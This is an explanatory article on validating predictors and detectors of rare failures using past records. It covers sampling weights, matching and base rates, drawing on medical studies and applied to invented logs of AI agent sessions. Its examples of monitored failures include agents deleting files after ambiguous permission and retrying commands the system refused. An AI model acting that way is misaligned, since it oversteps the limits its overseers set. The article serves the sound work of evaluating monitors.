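# Validating predictors of rare failures on deployment logs: sampling, matching, index dates and observation windows

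## What is being tested when a predictor of rare failures is run on past records?

A predictor of rare failures is a rule or statistical model that uses what a person or system has done so far to score the chance that an uncommon harm will follow. Hospitals run such models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and researchers have built others for suicide, dementia and cancer. More recently, researchers have started to build them for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to work through a task in many steps. The usual way to find out how well a predictor works before relying on it is to run it on old records whose outcomes are known, which the medical literature calls validation.

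The result depends heavily on how the researcher prepares the records. Two teams can test the same predictor at the same hospital and reach quite different conclusions because they made different choices about which patients to include and when to score them. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from medicine, which has large archives of patient records and many rare outcomes worth predicting.

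### Records, predictors and detectors

A longitudinal record is a series of dated entries about one person or system. Rijnbeek and Reps give an example in *Patient-Level Prediction*, a handbook chapter on models built from health databases. One patient has an entry for high blood pressure on 1 May 2001, one for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) on 1 June and one for a stroke on 1 July. Another has atrial fibrillation on 1 June 2000, high blood pressure on 1 October and no stroke. Suppose a model has to predict on the day of the atrial fibrillation entry who will have a stroke within a year. It can use high blood pressure as a clue only for the first patient, because the second patient's entry did not exist until four months after the prediction was due.

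An AI agent's record is organized by steps rather than by dates, as the patient's was. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes one from a web-research task, in which the agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Each of the seven steps lists the tool, the search query or page, and the agent's stated confidence. Confidence falls from 70% to 55% over four searches, rises to 85% when the agent opens the page on the right man, and ends at 95%. That run came from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. A log is the same kind of record, kept during a person's or system's ordinary activity, and a session is one bounded run in an AI system's log.

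A predictor scores a record before the failure, whereas a detector recognises a failure that is under way or already past. The same signal can work much better for detection than for prediction. Li and colleagues measured this difference using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The agent's stated confidence at the last step separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal they tried exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at nine tenths. Their explanation is that agents keep changing direction, so early confidence concerns a line of search that the agent later drops.

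Other signals may work better early in a run. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple linear classifiers on a model's internal activations and report that these predict eventual task failure from the first round of interaction. Some of that success could come from detecting how difficult the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's measured success remains when runs of the same model on the same task are compared. "Failure" in this work also means an unsolved task, which is common. The agents that Li and colleagues tested answered only 32% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. The distinction between detecting and predicting failure also applies to rare harms, but the AUROC figures may not carry over.

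### The timeline

Every test of a predictor fixes an index date, the moment at which the predictor scores the record using only earlier data. In an agent log, the index date is a step. The observation window is the stretch before the index date whose data feed the predictor. The prediction horizon is the later stretch in which a failure counts as predicted. There may be a gap between the index date and the horizon, which the test leaves out. *Actionwave* (2026), a benchmark for predictions from bedside monitoring signals, writes the index date as T, the window length as W, the gap as G and the horizon length as H. The predictor uses data from the interval [T − W, T), and the label comes from [T + G, T + G + H). The round bracket excludes the endpoint, so no instant belongs to both intervals.

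*Deep EHR* (2018), a study that forecast chronic diseases from doctors' notes, used a twelve-month window, a three-month gap and a six-month horizon. For an index date of 1 January 2016, the model would use the notes from 2015, skip January to March, and predict whether a diagnosis would occur between April and September. The gap was meant to keep the model from relying on notes written just before the diagnosis, when the doctor may already have suspected it. For an agent, the index date could be step 30, with a window of 20 steps, a gap of 5 and a horizon of 20. The predictor would then use steps 10 to 29 to predict whether a failure will occur in steps 35 to 54.

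The researcher needs a rule in advance for records that don't fit this scheme well. If the failure happened before the index date, there is no first failure left to predict, and *Actionwave* excludes such records. In the agent example, a failure at step 32 falls in the gap, so it is not a hit, but it is not clearly a non-failure either. A patient who leaves the database two months into a six-month horizon may have fallen ill in the third month, so a negative label requires enough follow-up.

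Papers are easy to misread because they use different terms for the gap and the horizon. *Deep EHR* calls the horizon the "prediction window". *Cerebra* (2026), a system for assessing dementia risk, uses "prediction window" for the gap and "label window" for the horizon. Rijnbeek and Reps call the horizon "time-at-risk".

### The measures

Most predictors return a number, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a record is flagged. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine the effects of this choice using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour.

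Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of failures that the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-failures that it flags, here 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours (36%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged records that are failures, here 414 of 578 (72%). Van Calster and colleagues point out that recall is conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction, while precision is conditional on the flag. Whoever has to act on an alarm therefore needs to know the precision.

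AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the records, so it needs no threshold. For ADNEX it was 0.91. Dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave it at 0.91, but surgeons who trusted the new numbers would then treat hardly anyone for cancer. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of a hundred records with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should be failures. ADNEX's calibration was somewhat off, with 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted risks.

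### A million sessions and 200 failures

In the ADNEX data almost half the women had the condition. Rare failures are another matter, because precision depends on the base rate, the share of all records that contain a failure. With Se for recall, FPR for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate,

precision = Se·π / (Se·π + FPR·(1 − π)).

The numerator is the share of all records that are failures and were flagged, and the second term in the denominator is the share that are false alarms.

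In an invented log of 1,000,000 agent sessions, 200 contain a failure, so π is 0.0002. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% scores every finished session. It flags 160 of the 200 failures and 9,998 of the 999,800 harmless sessions. Its precision is therefore 160 out of 10,158, or 1.6%, and a reviewer has to open about 63 flagged sessions for each real failure. Yet the detector is good by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.895 if it returns only a yes or a no (counting ties as half).

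Raising recall to 100% lifts precision only to 2.0%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% lifts it to 13.8%. A detector with ADNEX's recall and false-positive rate, which are respectable at a base rate of 49%, would flag more than 356,000 of the million sessions to find 191 failures, a precision of about 0.05%.

Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He considered a small installation that writes a million audit records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even with perfect recall, about two thirds of the alarms are real if the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, and only around 2% are real if it is 1 in 1,000. He expected that people would not respond to alarms that were so rarely real. He admitted that his intrusion frequencies were assumptions, but the arithmetic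 holds for any log with a similar base rate.

Suicide prediction is the medical counterpart. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.93. For a model whose recall is ten times its false-positive rate, roughly the best ratio in the literature reviewed, it calculated a precision of 17% in populations with a medium rate of suicidal behaviour and 0.1% in those with a low rate. By the formula above, these figures correspond to base rates of about 1 in 50 and 1 in 10,000. The invented log is much closer to the low-rate population.

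### A figure belongs to a stated task

Precision is the measure most exposed to the base rate, but none of these numbers is a property of the predictor alone. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a commercial model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes. At one of their four US health systems, the University of Michigan, they computed its performance in several ways, all at the same threshold:

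| What counts as one prediction | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital visit | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
| Each score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 25% | 2% |
| Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 22% | 3% |
| Each score, sepsis at any later time in the stay | 0.72 | 19% | 13% |

The model, the patients and the threshold are the same in every row. Precision per score rises with the horizon because a longer horizon leaves more time for sepsis to follow, which raises the base rate. The ranking gets slightly worse as the horizon lengthens. Results also differ between hospitals. Per visit, AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.82 in Michigan, and the score at which the model reached 60% recall was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta.

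A validation therefore estimates how the predictor performs for a stated set of records, index date, horizon and threshold. Comparing two AUROCs can mislead when the horizons differ. The review *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* notes that a model predicting delirium 12 hours ahead may seem stronger partly because it has data from just before onset, while a weaker-looking model that runs at admission may be more useful.

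Calling a model "validated" suggests that it has passed some test once and for all, and according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, people wrongly take the word as a sign of approval for clinical use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary by place and change over time. That seems right as a warning against the label, but it gives little help in choosing a test. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) is more practical. It recommends naming the population and setting in which the model is to work and estimating its performance there, instead of on whatever data happen to be available.

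### Cohorts and case-control samples

The direct way to do this is with a cohort design. Every eligible record enters at an index date that someone could have identified at the time, such as the day of a diagnosis or the tenth step of a session, and the researcher follows it forward to see whether a failure occurs. Because this keeps the real proportion of failures, the measured precision is also real.

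If a reviewer needs two minutes to decide whether a session contains a failure, labelling the million sessions takes over 33,000 hours. A small random sample doesn't solve this problem, because 1,000 sessions drawn from the log contain 0.2 failures on average, and about four in five such samples contain none. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a predictor needs an expensive laboratory measurement for every patient.

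So researchers often start from the failures. In a case-control design, they collect records in which the failure occurred (the cases) and compare them with a sample of records in which it did not (the controls). A few people can label all 200 failures and 2,000 harmless sessions in two weeks. When the sample comes from a fully listed log, this is a nested case-control design, which *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* describes as more efficient than using the full cohort for rare outcomes. The researcher then knows each record's probability of selection and can use sampling weights to restore the original proportions.

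Without that correction, the proportions are artificial. Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, built models of early-onset gastrointestinal cancer both ways. In their cohorts, 0.12% to 0.17% of patients developed the disease within two years, compared with about 9% in the samples with ten controls per case. The raw risks their models predicted were far too high when tested on a later cohort. Ranking, measured by AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), was better with a cohort design for one of three algorithms and with a case-control design for the other two. A model built on case-control data can be good, provided someone tests it on records in their real proportions and corrects its risks.

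AUROC does not depend directly on the proportion of failures in the sample, but it can still change with the study design. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reports an AUROC above 0.80 for case-control models and around 0.70 for cohort models, with the same source population, predictors and model architecture. Because the comparison was between whole designs, it does not show which part of the design caused the difference. Timing may be one cause. In a case-control study, it is easy to count back from the date of the failure, which nobody knows when the predictor is in use, and data from just before the failure then carry too much weight in the result (temporal bias). A case-control study differs from the full cohort in how it samples records, matches controls to cases, sets the index date and the windows around it, and defines a failure,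 and each of these can change the measured accuracy on its own.

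## Can a sample of failures and non-failures stand in for the whole log?

A sample can stand in for the whole log if every record had some chance of being sampled and the researcher knows what that chance was. Suppose a researcher takes all 200 failures from the example log of 1,000,000 sessions and draws 1,000 controls at random from the 999,800 harmless sessions. The detector flags 160 of the failures and 10 of the controls. On a simple count, 160 of the 170 flagged sessions are failures, a precision of 94%.

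That is far too high, because the sample holds every failure but only about one in a thousand of the harmless sessions. Each control had a probability of 1,000/999,800 of entering the sample, so it stands for 999.8 sessions, and the 10 flagged controls stand for 9,998 false alarms. Precision is then 160 out of 10,158, or 1.6%, the same as for the full log. The number of records that a sampled record stands for is its sampling weight,

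w = 1/p,

where p is the record's probability of entering the sample. The reasoning behind it is short. A harmless session that the detector would flag enters the sample with probability p and then counts 1/p times, so on average it contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the total. Adding up all such sessions gives the true number of false alarms on average. The failures here have a weight of 1, because all of them are in the sample. If the researcher had time for only 150 of them, chosen at random, each would have a weight of 1.33.

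Recall and the false-positive rate need no correction in this sample, because all failures have the same weight and so do all controls.

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested the weighting on 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a leg vein. Ultrasound found a clot in 289 of them. A blood test was abnormal in 271 of these patients and in 621 of the 1,006 others, so its precision was 30%. They then drew 100 samples at each ratio of one, two, three or four controls (patients without a clot) per case. With one control per case, about 178 of the 289 controls had an abnormal result, so precision without weights would be 60%. Giving each control a weight of 3.48 brought precision back to 30%, and weighting also gave 30% at the other ratios. This was an easy test because 22% of the patients had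 a clot, so the weights were small.

All 1,295 patients had the ultrasound. A nested case-control sample reduces the number of records on which the predictor must be run, but someone must already know which records are failures. If a detector takes little compute, it is simpler to score all million sessions and count the alarms, and calculating precision then requires no controls. Sampling is useful when scoring takes a lot of compute, for instance when a large model has to reread each session in full.

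### Sessions of unequal length

So far, every harmless session had the same chance of selection. This changes when the predictor scores sessions that are still running, because a fair control for a session that failed at step 40 must also have reached step 40. Incidence density sampling provides such controls. The researcher lists every session with its length and, if it failed, the step where it failed. For each failure, the researcher finds the other sessions that had run at least as far without failing and randomly draws a fixed number of controls from them. The failing session and all the sessions eligible as its controls form the risk set. Each control has the same index date as its matched failure.

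Kamps, Runhaar and colleagues (2023) did this with Dutch general-practice records in *Comorbidity in incident osteoarthritis cases and matched controls*, though they were studying which illnesses accompany osteoarthritis, not testing a predictor. They compared 79,937 newly diagnosed people with 318,206 who had no osteoarthritis diagnosis on the same date but could still be diagnosed later. Many studies instead choose controls who stay free of the disease until the end of the study. Kamps and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison group unusually healthy. Those controls also could not have been identified at the index date.

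Incidence density sampling can draw the same session several times, and it can use a session that fails at step 40 as a control for one that failed at step 10. For validation, *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* advises keeping only one entry per subject, which is the failure entry if there is one and otherwise a randomly chosen control entry. Shin and Saegusa (2024), in *Nested case–control sampling without replacement*, study a variant that removes controls from the pool once they are drawn, and adapt the weights to it.

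Long sessions are over-represented among the controls because they belong to more risk sets. Suppose a small log has failures at steps 10, 20 and 40, and one control is drawn per failure. The number of other sessions still running is 100 at step 10, 50 at step 20 and 20 at step 40. A session that ends at step 15 can be drawn only at the first failure, with a probability of 1/100. One that runs past step 40 can be drawn at all three, with probabilities of 1/100, 1/50 and 1/20. The probability that it is never drawn is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.922, so it enters the sample with a probability of 7.8%. Its weight is about 13, compared with 100 for the short session.

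The general formula for control i is

pᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ [1 − m/(nⱼ − 1)].

The product runs over the failures j for which the control was eligible, m is the number of controls per failure, and nⱼ is the size of the risk set, from which we subtract 1 for the failing session. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier form, after the survival estimator that multiplies the chances of getting through each successive event, which here is a draw.

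In the small log, the 20 longest sessions make up about a fifth of those that never fail, but on average they supply more than half of the controls. If the detector falsely flags 10% of these long sessions and 1% of the shorter ones, its false-positive rate is 2.8% across all sessions that never fail, but would be about 5.8% among the unweighted controls. The false-positive rate therefore needs correcting here, although it did not in the simple random sample. *Weighted metrics* gives an example in which 48 women and 48 men never have the event, but the men leave the study earlier. Women then make up 75% of the controls, and weighting brings their share back to 50%.

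In any one sample, the controls' weights rarely add up to the number of non-failures in the log, so the researcher multiplies them all by a constant that corrects the sum. Instead of using the product formula, the researcher can fit a logistic regression to the full list of non-failures to predict selection from length of follow-up and any matching variables. The two methods gave very similar results in the comparison below.

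Many sessions in agent logs are short, and a session that ends before the earliest failure is never in a risk set. It therefore cannot be selected as a control, and no other control represents it. If the predictor can raise false alarms on such sessions, the researcher has to sample them separately.

### Weighted measures

Once each record has its weight, the usual measures follow by adding up weights instead of counting records:

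recall = (sum of weights of flagged failures) / (sum of weights of all failures)

precision = (sum of weights of flagged failures) / (sum of weights of all flagged records)

These formulas assume that every record's outcome is known. If some records end before the prediction horizon does, a weighted survival curve can be used to estimate the share of flagged records that fail within the horizon. At each failure time, the curve uses the total weight of the records that fail instead of their number, and the total weight of the records still at risk instead of theirs.

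The C-index extends AUROC to failures that happen at different times. It is the share of usable pairs of records in which the one that failed earlier had the higher predicted risk. A pair is usable if it is clear which record failed first. With Cₖ for the number of correctly ordered pairs that count towards record k and Dₖ for the number of wrongly ordered ones, the weighted form is

C = Σ wₖCₖ / Σ wₖ(Cₖ + Dₖ).

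*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* reports how much difference this makes for BOADICEA, a model that predicts breast cancer within ten years from family history, genetic variants and other risk factors. The full cohort had 4,377 women in Rotterdam, of whom 163 developed the disease. The researchers drew 100 samples, each with 163 cases and 163 controls, and compared the results with those for the full cohort. The observed-to-expected ratio is the observed number of cancers divided by the number predicted, so a well-calibrated model has a ratio of 1.

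| Measure | Full cohort | Sample, unweighted | Sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.69 | 18.38 | 1.68 |
| Gain in C-index from adding the genetic score | 10% | 7% | 10% |

The ratio of 18 arises because half the women in each sample had cancer while the model predicted risks of a few percent. Anyone who saw that ratio would suspect a mistake, but a C-index of 0.61 looks plausible, so this much smaller error is more dangerous. The unweighted calibration slope made the model's predictions look too extreme, when in the full cohort they were not extreme enough. Someone deciding whether the genetic score was worth its cost would have underestimated its value by almost a third.

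The paper attributes the low C-index to how the controls are chosen. They resemble the cases in follow-up time, so any predictor related to follow-up time separates the two groups less well. The mix of pairs probably also lowers the C-index. With 163 cases and 163 controls, both women developed cancer in roughly a third of the usable pairs, compared with about 2% in the full cohort. Predicting which of two women will develop cancer first is usually harder than telling a woman who will develop it from one who won't.

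The last column shows the average agreement over 100 samples, but a researcher has only one sample. Also, 3.7% of the women developed cancer, so each control stood for about 26 women on average, far fewer than the 1,000 in the example log. The paper also cites a simulation study in which calibration measures from sampled data got worse when only 5% of subjects had the outcome. That study used cross-validation to test models on the same data used to build them, which may explain some of the difference.

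### Drawing the comparison group before looking at outcomes

In a case-cohort design, the researcher draws a random fraction α of the whole log, regardless of outcome, and then adds all the failures that this "subcohort" missed. With α = 0.001, the subcohort of the example log would have 1,000 sessions and most likely no failures, so the final sample would be almost identical to the one above. The design is more useful when there are several kinds of failure, because a team can use the same subcohort to test one detector for leaked data and another for deleted files. Incidence density sampling ties the controls to one set of failures.

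The simplest weighting scheme, named after Barlow, gives each non-failure in the subcohort a weight of 1/α. According to *Case-cohort design in practice*, the sum of the weights then estimates the size of the full risk set, so the weights can also be used to estimate absolute risks. An older scheme by Prentice gives members of the subcohort a weight of 1 and requires a further step to estimate absolute risks.

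Sanderson, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Derivation and assessment of risk prediction models using case-cohort data*, tested the design on simulated heart-disease outcomes for 6,773 Icelandic men. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times at each of 18 sampling fractions between 1% and 90%. Without weights, the C-index was substantially too low when the fraction was small. Counting each pair of two cases once and each pair of a case and a control 1/α times, where α is the sampling fraction, brought it back to the full-cohort value. However, models built on small fractions still tended to predict risks that were too high, and their predictions varied a lot between samples.

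They found that the C-index was reasonably precise, compared with the full cohort, if α was above 40%. For the example log this would mean 400,000 sessions, but I would be wrong to carry the figure over, 

because 27% of the men in the original cohort had a coronary event. When only 0.02% of the records are failures, the scarcity of failures limits the precision of a C-index long before the number of controls does.

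### Correcting predicted risks

The sampling fraction also corrects the inflated risks that a model learns from a case-control sample. Suppose that, among sessions with certain features, the log contains a failures and b harmless sessions, and the sample takes all the failures and a fraction f of the harmless sessions. The odds of failure are a/b in the log and a/(f·b) in the sample. Multiplying the sample odds by f therefore gives the true odds, or, in logarithms,

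log-odds in the log = log-odds in the sample + ln f.

In the example, f is about 0.001 and ln f is −6.91. If a model trained on the 1,200 sampled sessions predicts a 50% risk for a session, the log-odds are 0. Adding ln f gives corrected log-odds of −6.91, or a risk of 0.1%. A predicted risk of 94% becomes 1.6%, as the precision did. If the sample includes only a fraction g of the failures, the correction also subtracts ln g.

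The correction shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. It requires that all harmless sessions had the same chance of selection. If long sessions were more likely to be selected, it is safer to train the model with sampling weights. A model like BOADICEA, which already predicts risk in the general population, doesn't need this shift when tested on a case-control sample, but the observed frequencies in the sample must be weighted.

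### A few heavy controls

Weights remove the bias but magnify the effect of chance differences between samples. In the example, every flagged control counts as 1,000 false alarms. If the random draw had included 5 flagged controls instead of 10, the estimated precision would be 3.1%, and with 15 it would be 1.1%. The problem is worse for detectors with fewer false positives. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags an average of one of the 1,000 controls, but in 37% of samples it flags none, and the estimated precision is then 100% with or without weights.

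Many studies use four controls for each case (here, a failure). *Effect of adverse events on non-adherence and study non-completion in malaria chemoprevention*, an analysis of a trial in pregnant women, did so on the grounds that further controls add very little. That rule comes from studies of association, which test whether a trait is more common among cases. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*, explain that quite different considerations apply to a marker used to classify people, and derive the best ratio for estimating the ROC curve and the area under it.

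Four controls per failure are far too few to estimate precision when the false-positive rate is low. The detector's recall of 80%, measured on 200 failures, has a relative standard error of 3.5%. Its false-positive rate of 1%, measured on 1,000 controls, has a relative standard error of 31%. Reducing that to 3.5% would take about 79,000 controls, or nearly 400 per failure. With four per failure, the estimated false-positive rate would be based on only about eight sessions with false alarms.

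Failures can also carry large weights. *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, by Holtman, Berger and colleagues, describes a two-phase design for when establishing the outcome is expensive. Everyone takes the test, but only those who test positive and a random sample of the rest get the full examination. In the example log, reviewers would read the 10,158 flagged sessions and perhaps 10,000 of the 989,842 others, which include the 40 failures the detector missed. Two out of three such samples contain none of the 40, and the estimated recall is then 100%. If the reviewers find one, it stands for 99 failures and the estimate drops to 62%. Almost no single sample of this size would give the true recall of 80%.

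Weights are also accurate only if the sampling probabilities behind them are accurate. Ten Haaf and Steyerberg (2016), in *Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies*, examined a lung cancer model from Montreal in which 1,288 controls represented more than 3 million people. The study was not nested in a listed cohort, so the weights rested on assumptions. Its designers let response rates differ between men and women but not by age, and they used one constant for the proportion of Canadians living in Montreal, regardless of people's other characteristics. Weighting raised the odds ratio for a smoking index from 10.1 to 31.5, although the controls were not matched on smoking, and raised the c-statistic (the equivalent of AUROC) from 0.81 to 0.89. Ten Haaf and Steyerberg note that the resulting risks could not be checked within the study, because the true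 level of risk in each group was unknown. With a complete log, the researcher sets the sampling probabilities, so the weights do not depend on such assumptions.

### Records with no chance of selection

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of records that had no chance of being selected. Reviewers can easily create this problem by discarding sessions they find hard to judge. Suppose that 10,000 of the harmless sessions in the example log are borderline, such as sessions where an agent deleted files after ambiguous permission, and that the detector flags 5,000 of them. It flags only 4,998 of the 989,800 clearly harmless sessions, or 0.5%. A researcher who draws controls only from the clear sessions, but weights them to represent all harmless sessions, will estimate precision at about 3.1% instead of 1.6%. Leaving out unclear failures inflates recall in the same way. If the detector catches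 140 of 150 clear failures and 20 of 50 unclear ones, recall is 80%, but counting only the clear failures gives 93%.

This is spectrum bias, which in medicine usually arises when researchers recruit patients with an established diagnosis from one place and healthy volunteers from another. Holtman and colleagues explain that advanced disease is easier to detect, while healthy people lack the other illnesses that can also turn a test positive. The bias can reverse if all the controls have an illness that closely mimics the disease, because the measured false-positive rate is then too high. They still consider studies with healthy controls useful early on, because a test that does badly even in those studies isn't worth pursuing. The same reasoning would apply to a detector that cannot tell blatant misbehaviour from routine work.

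A test's accuracy varies between kinds of patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call this variation a spectrum effect, and call it a bias only when it also changes the probability of disease that a test result implies. The example shows bias in this sense, because the estimated precision doubles.

Reviews of medical tests have tried to measure the bias, mostly with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the test flags a case divided by the odds that it flags a non-case. For the example detector, it is (80/20)/(1/99) = 396. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of 184 accuracy studies found that case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold compared with cohort designs. If 396 were three times too high and recall were right, the false-positive rate would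 be 2.9%, precision would be 0.5%, and reviewers would open about 185 flagged sessions per failure instead of 63.

Holtman and colleagues cite a larger average overestimate, a factor of five. This figure is frequently used but uncertain, because it comes from only five studies with severe cases and healthy controls. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so it is also consistent with no overestimate. Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy*, examined 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies. The meta-analyses that mixed study designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those restricted to clinically relevant patients (odds ratio 3.07, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 8.11).

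Newer results are less uniform. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* repeated its analysis without four studies that had used separate control groups and found no material change, though with five studies left, the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, accuracy was higher with diseased controls than with healthy ones, the opposite of the expected result. The pooled diagnostic odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four with diseased controls. The differences in sensitivity (89% versus 95%) and specificity (93% versus 96%) were much smaller. The two groups of studies also tested different AI systems on different images, so the choice of controls may explain little of the difference.

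All these figures come from comparing studies that differ in more than their controls, so a general correction, such as dividing a detector's odds ratio by three, would be hard to defend. Giving the borderline sessions a known chance of selection is better. In the example, the researcher could draw 500 of the 10,000 borderline sessions, with a weight of 20 each, and 1,000 of the clear ones, with a weight of 990 each. On average, the detector would flag 250 of the sampled borderline sessions and 5 of the clear ones. After weighting, each group represents about 5,000 false alarms, and precision returns to 1.6%. If nobody can identify the borderline sessions in advance, the researcher can draw controls from all the harmless sessions and keep the ones that reviewers find hard to judge.

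## What does matching failures to similar non-failures do to the measured accuracy?

Controls drawn at random from the harmless sessions may differ from the failures in other ways, such as being shorter, using fewer tools or coming from different customers. Many researchers remove some of these differences by matching, choosing for each failure one or more controls that share certain traits with it (in medicine, usually age and sex). Matching comes from research into causes, where it is useful, but in a test of accuracy it can make a good predictor look worthless.

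### Causes and clues

In the example log, 100,000 sessions are long and contain 180 of the 200 failures. The other 900,000 are short and contain 20. Suppose agents run commands in a shell (a text interface to the operating system) in 60% of long sessions and 10% of short ones, and that shell use has no influence on whether a session fails. Because most failures are long sessions, shell use appears in 55% of failures but only 15% of non-failures. The odds of shell use are then 6.9 times as high among the failures, and a team looking for causes might decide to remove shell access. If the team instead samples non-failures of the same length as the failures, it finds shell use in 55% of both groups. The odds ratio is then 1, which correctly shows no association between shell use and failure among sessions of the same length.

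Pearce, in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, gives two reasons for matching. It can be convenient, for instance when researchers pick a control admitted to hospital on the same day as the case, and it makes the estimate more precise under some conditions. Pearce also warns that matching does not by itself remove confounding (the kind of distortion that session length caused here), so the analysis may have to adjust for the matching traits too. Wacholder (1992) recommends matching only on traits whose confounding needs controlling, because a matched study usually cannot estimate the effect of a trait it matched on.

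This last drawback is serious in a test of accuracy, because a predictor doesn't have to rely on causes. A predictor that flags every session with shell use catches 55% of the failures and flags 15% of the harmless sessions, for an AUROC of 0.70. Shell use therefore helps predict which sessions failed, even though removing the shell would prevent none of the failures. In the matched sample, the same predictor has an AUROC of 0.50.

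### Matching on session length

The simplest detector for this log flags every long session. It works only on finished sessions, because a session's length isn't known until it ends. The rule catches 180 of the 200 failures (90% recall) and flags 99,820 of the 999,800 harmless sessions (a 10% false-positive rate). Its AUROC is 0.90.

Now a researcher draws five controls of the same length for each failure, which gives 900 long controls and 100 short ones. The rule flags 900 of these 1,000 controls, so the measured false-positive rate is 90% and the AUROC is 0.50. Any other number of controls per failure would give the same result, because the controls are matched to the failures on length and length can no longer separate them.

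Another signal might be that the agent retries a command after the system has refused it. Suppose this happens in 60% of the failures and 20% of the harmless sessions, whatever their length. Its AUROC is 0.70 in the full log, the same as for shell use, but matching affects the two quite differently:

| Signal | AUROC, full log | AUROC, controls matched on length | AUROC, full log, combined with length |
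|---|---|---|---|
| Long session | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Shell use | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Retried command | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

A team that used the matched sample to choose one signal would choose retried commands over length, although length is far better in the full log. The team would also overestimate the gain from adding retried commands to length by more than a factor of five. The AUROC rises by 0.20 in the matched sample (from 0.50 to 0.70) but by only 0.036 in the full log (from 0.90 to 0.936).

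Most detectors depend only partly on session length. The detector from the earlier examples has a recall of 80% and raises 9,998 false alarms in the full log. If half of these false alarms are in long sessions, it flags 5% of the harmless long sessions and 0.56% of the harmless short ones. Its false-positive rate is then 4.6% among the matched controls, compared with 1% in the full log. This lowers the AUROC only slightly, from 0.895 to 0.877. But if the researcher treats the 1,000 matched controls as a random sample of the harmless sessions, estimated precision drops from 1.6% to 0.35%, and reviewers would expect to open 286 flagged sessions for each failure they find, instead of 63.

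### How large the bias has been

*Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) compared results from matched and unmatched samples with the true performance, using simulated data and data from a study to identify critically ill patients. In matched samples, biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as a protein level in the blood) looked worse on their own than they really were, but the estimated improvement from adding a biomarker to known risk factors was 2 to 10 times too large. In some examples, matching reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. The bias was especially large for biomarkers that correlated strongly with the traits used for matching.

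Matching can make a valid biomarker look weaker on its own while exaggerating what it adds to other predictors. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease*, a review of biomarker research, warns that valid biomarkers look weaker because controls that share a trait with the cases also resemble them in everything that correlates with it. Pencina (2012), in *Caution Is Needed in the Interpretation of Added Value of Biomarkers*, shows how matching exaggerates added value with the example of heart disease, where age carries much of the information about risk. Matching on age removes that information, so a biomarker seems to contribute a lot, and the contribution shrinks when researchers test it in a cohort where age is available too.

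A narrow cohort can have a similar effect without any matching. Pencina mentions two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested similar biomarkers and disagreed on whether they improved risk prediction. The ages in one cohort spanned forty years and in the other only four, which he considers the fundamental difference between the papers.

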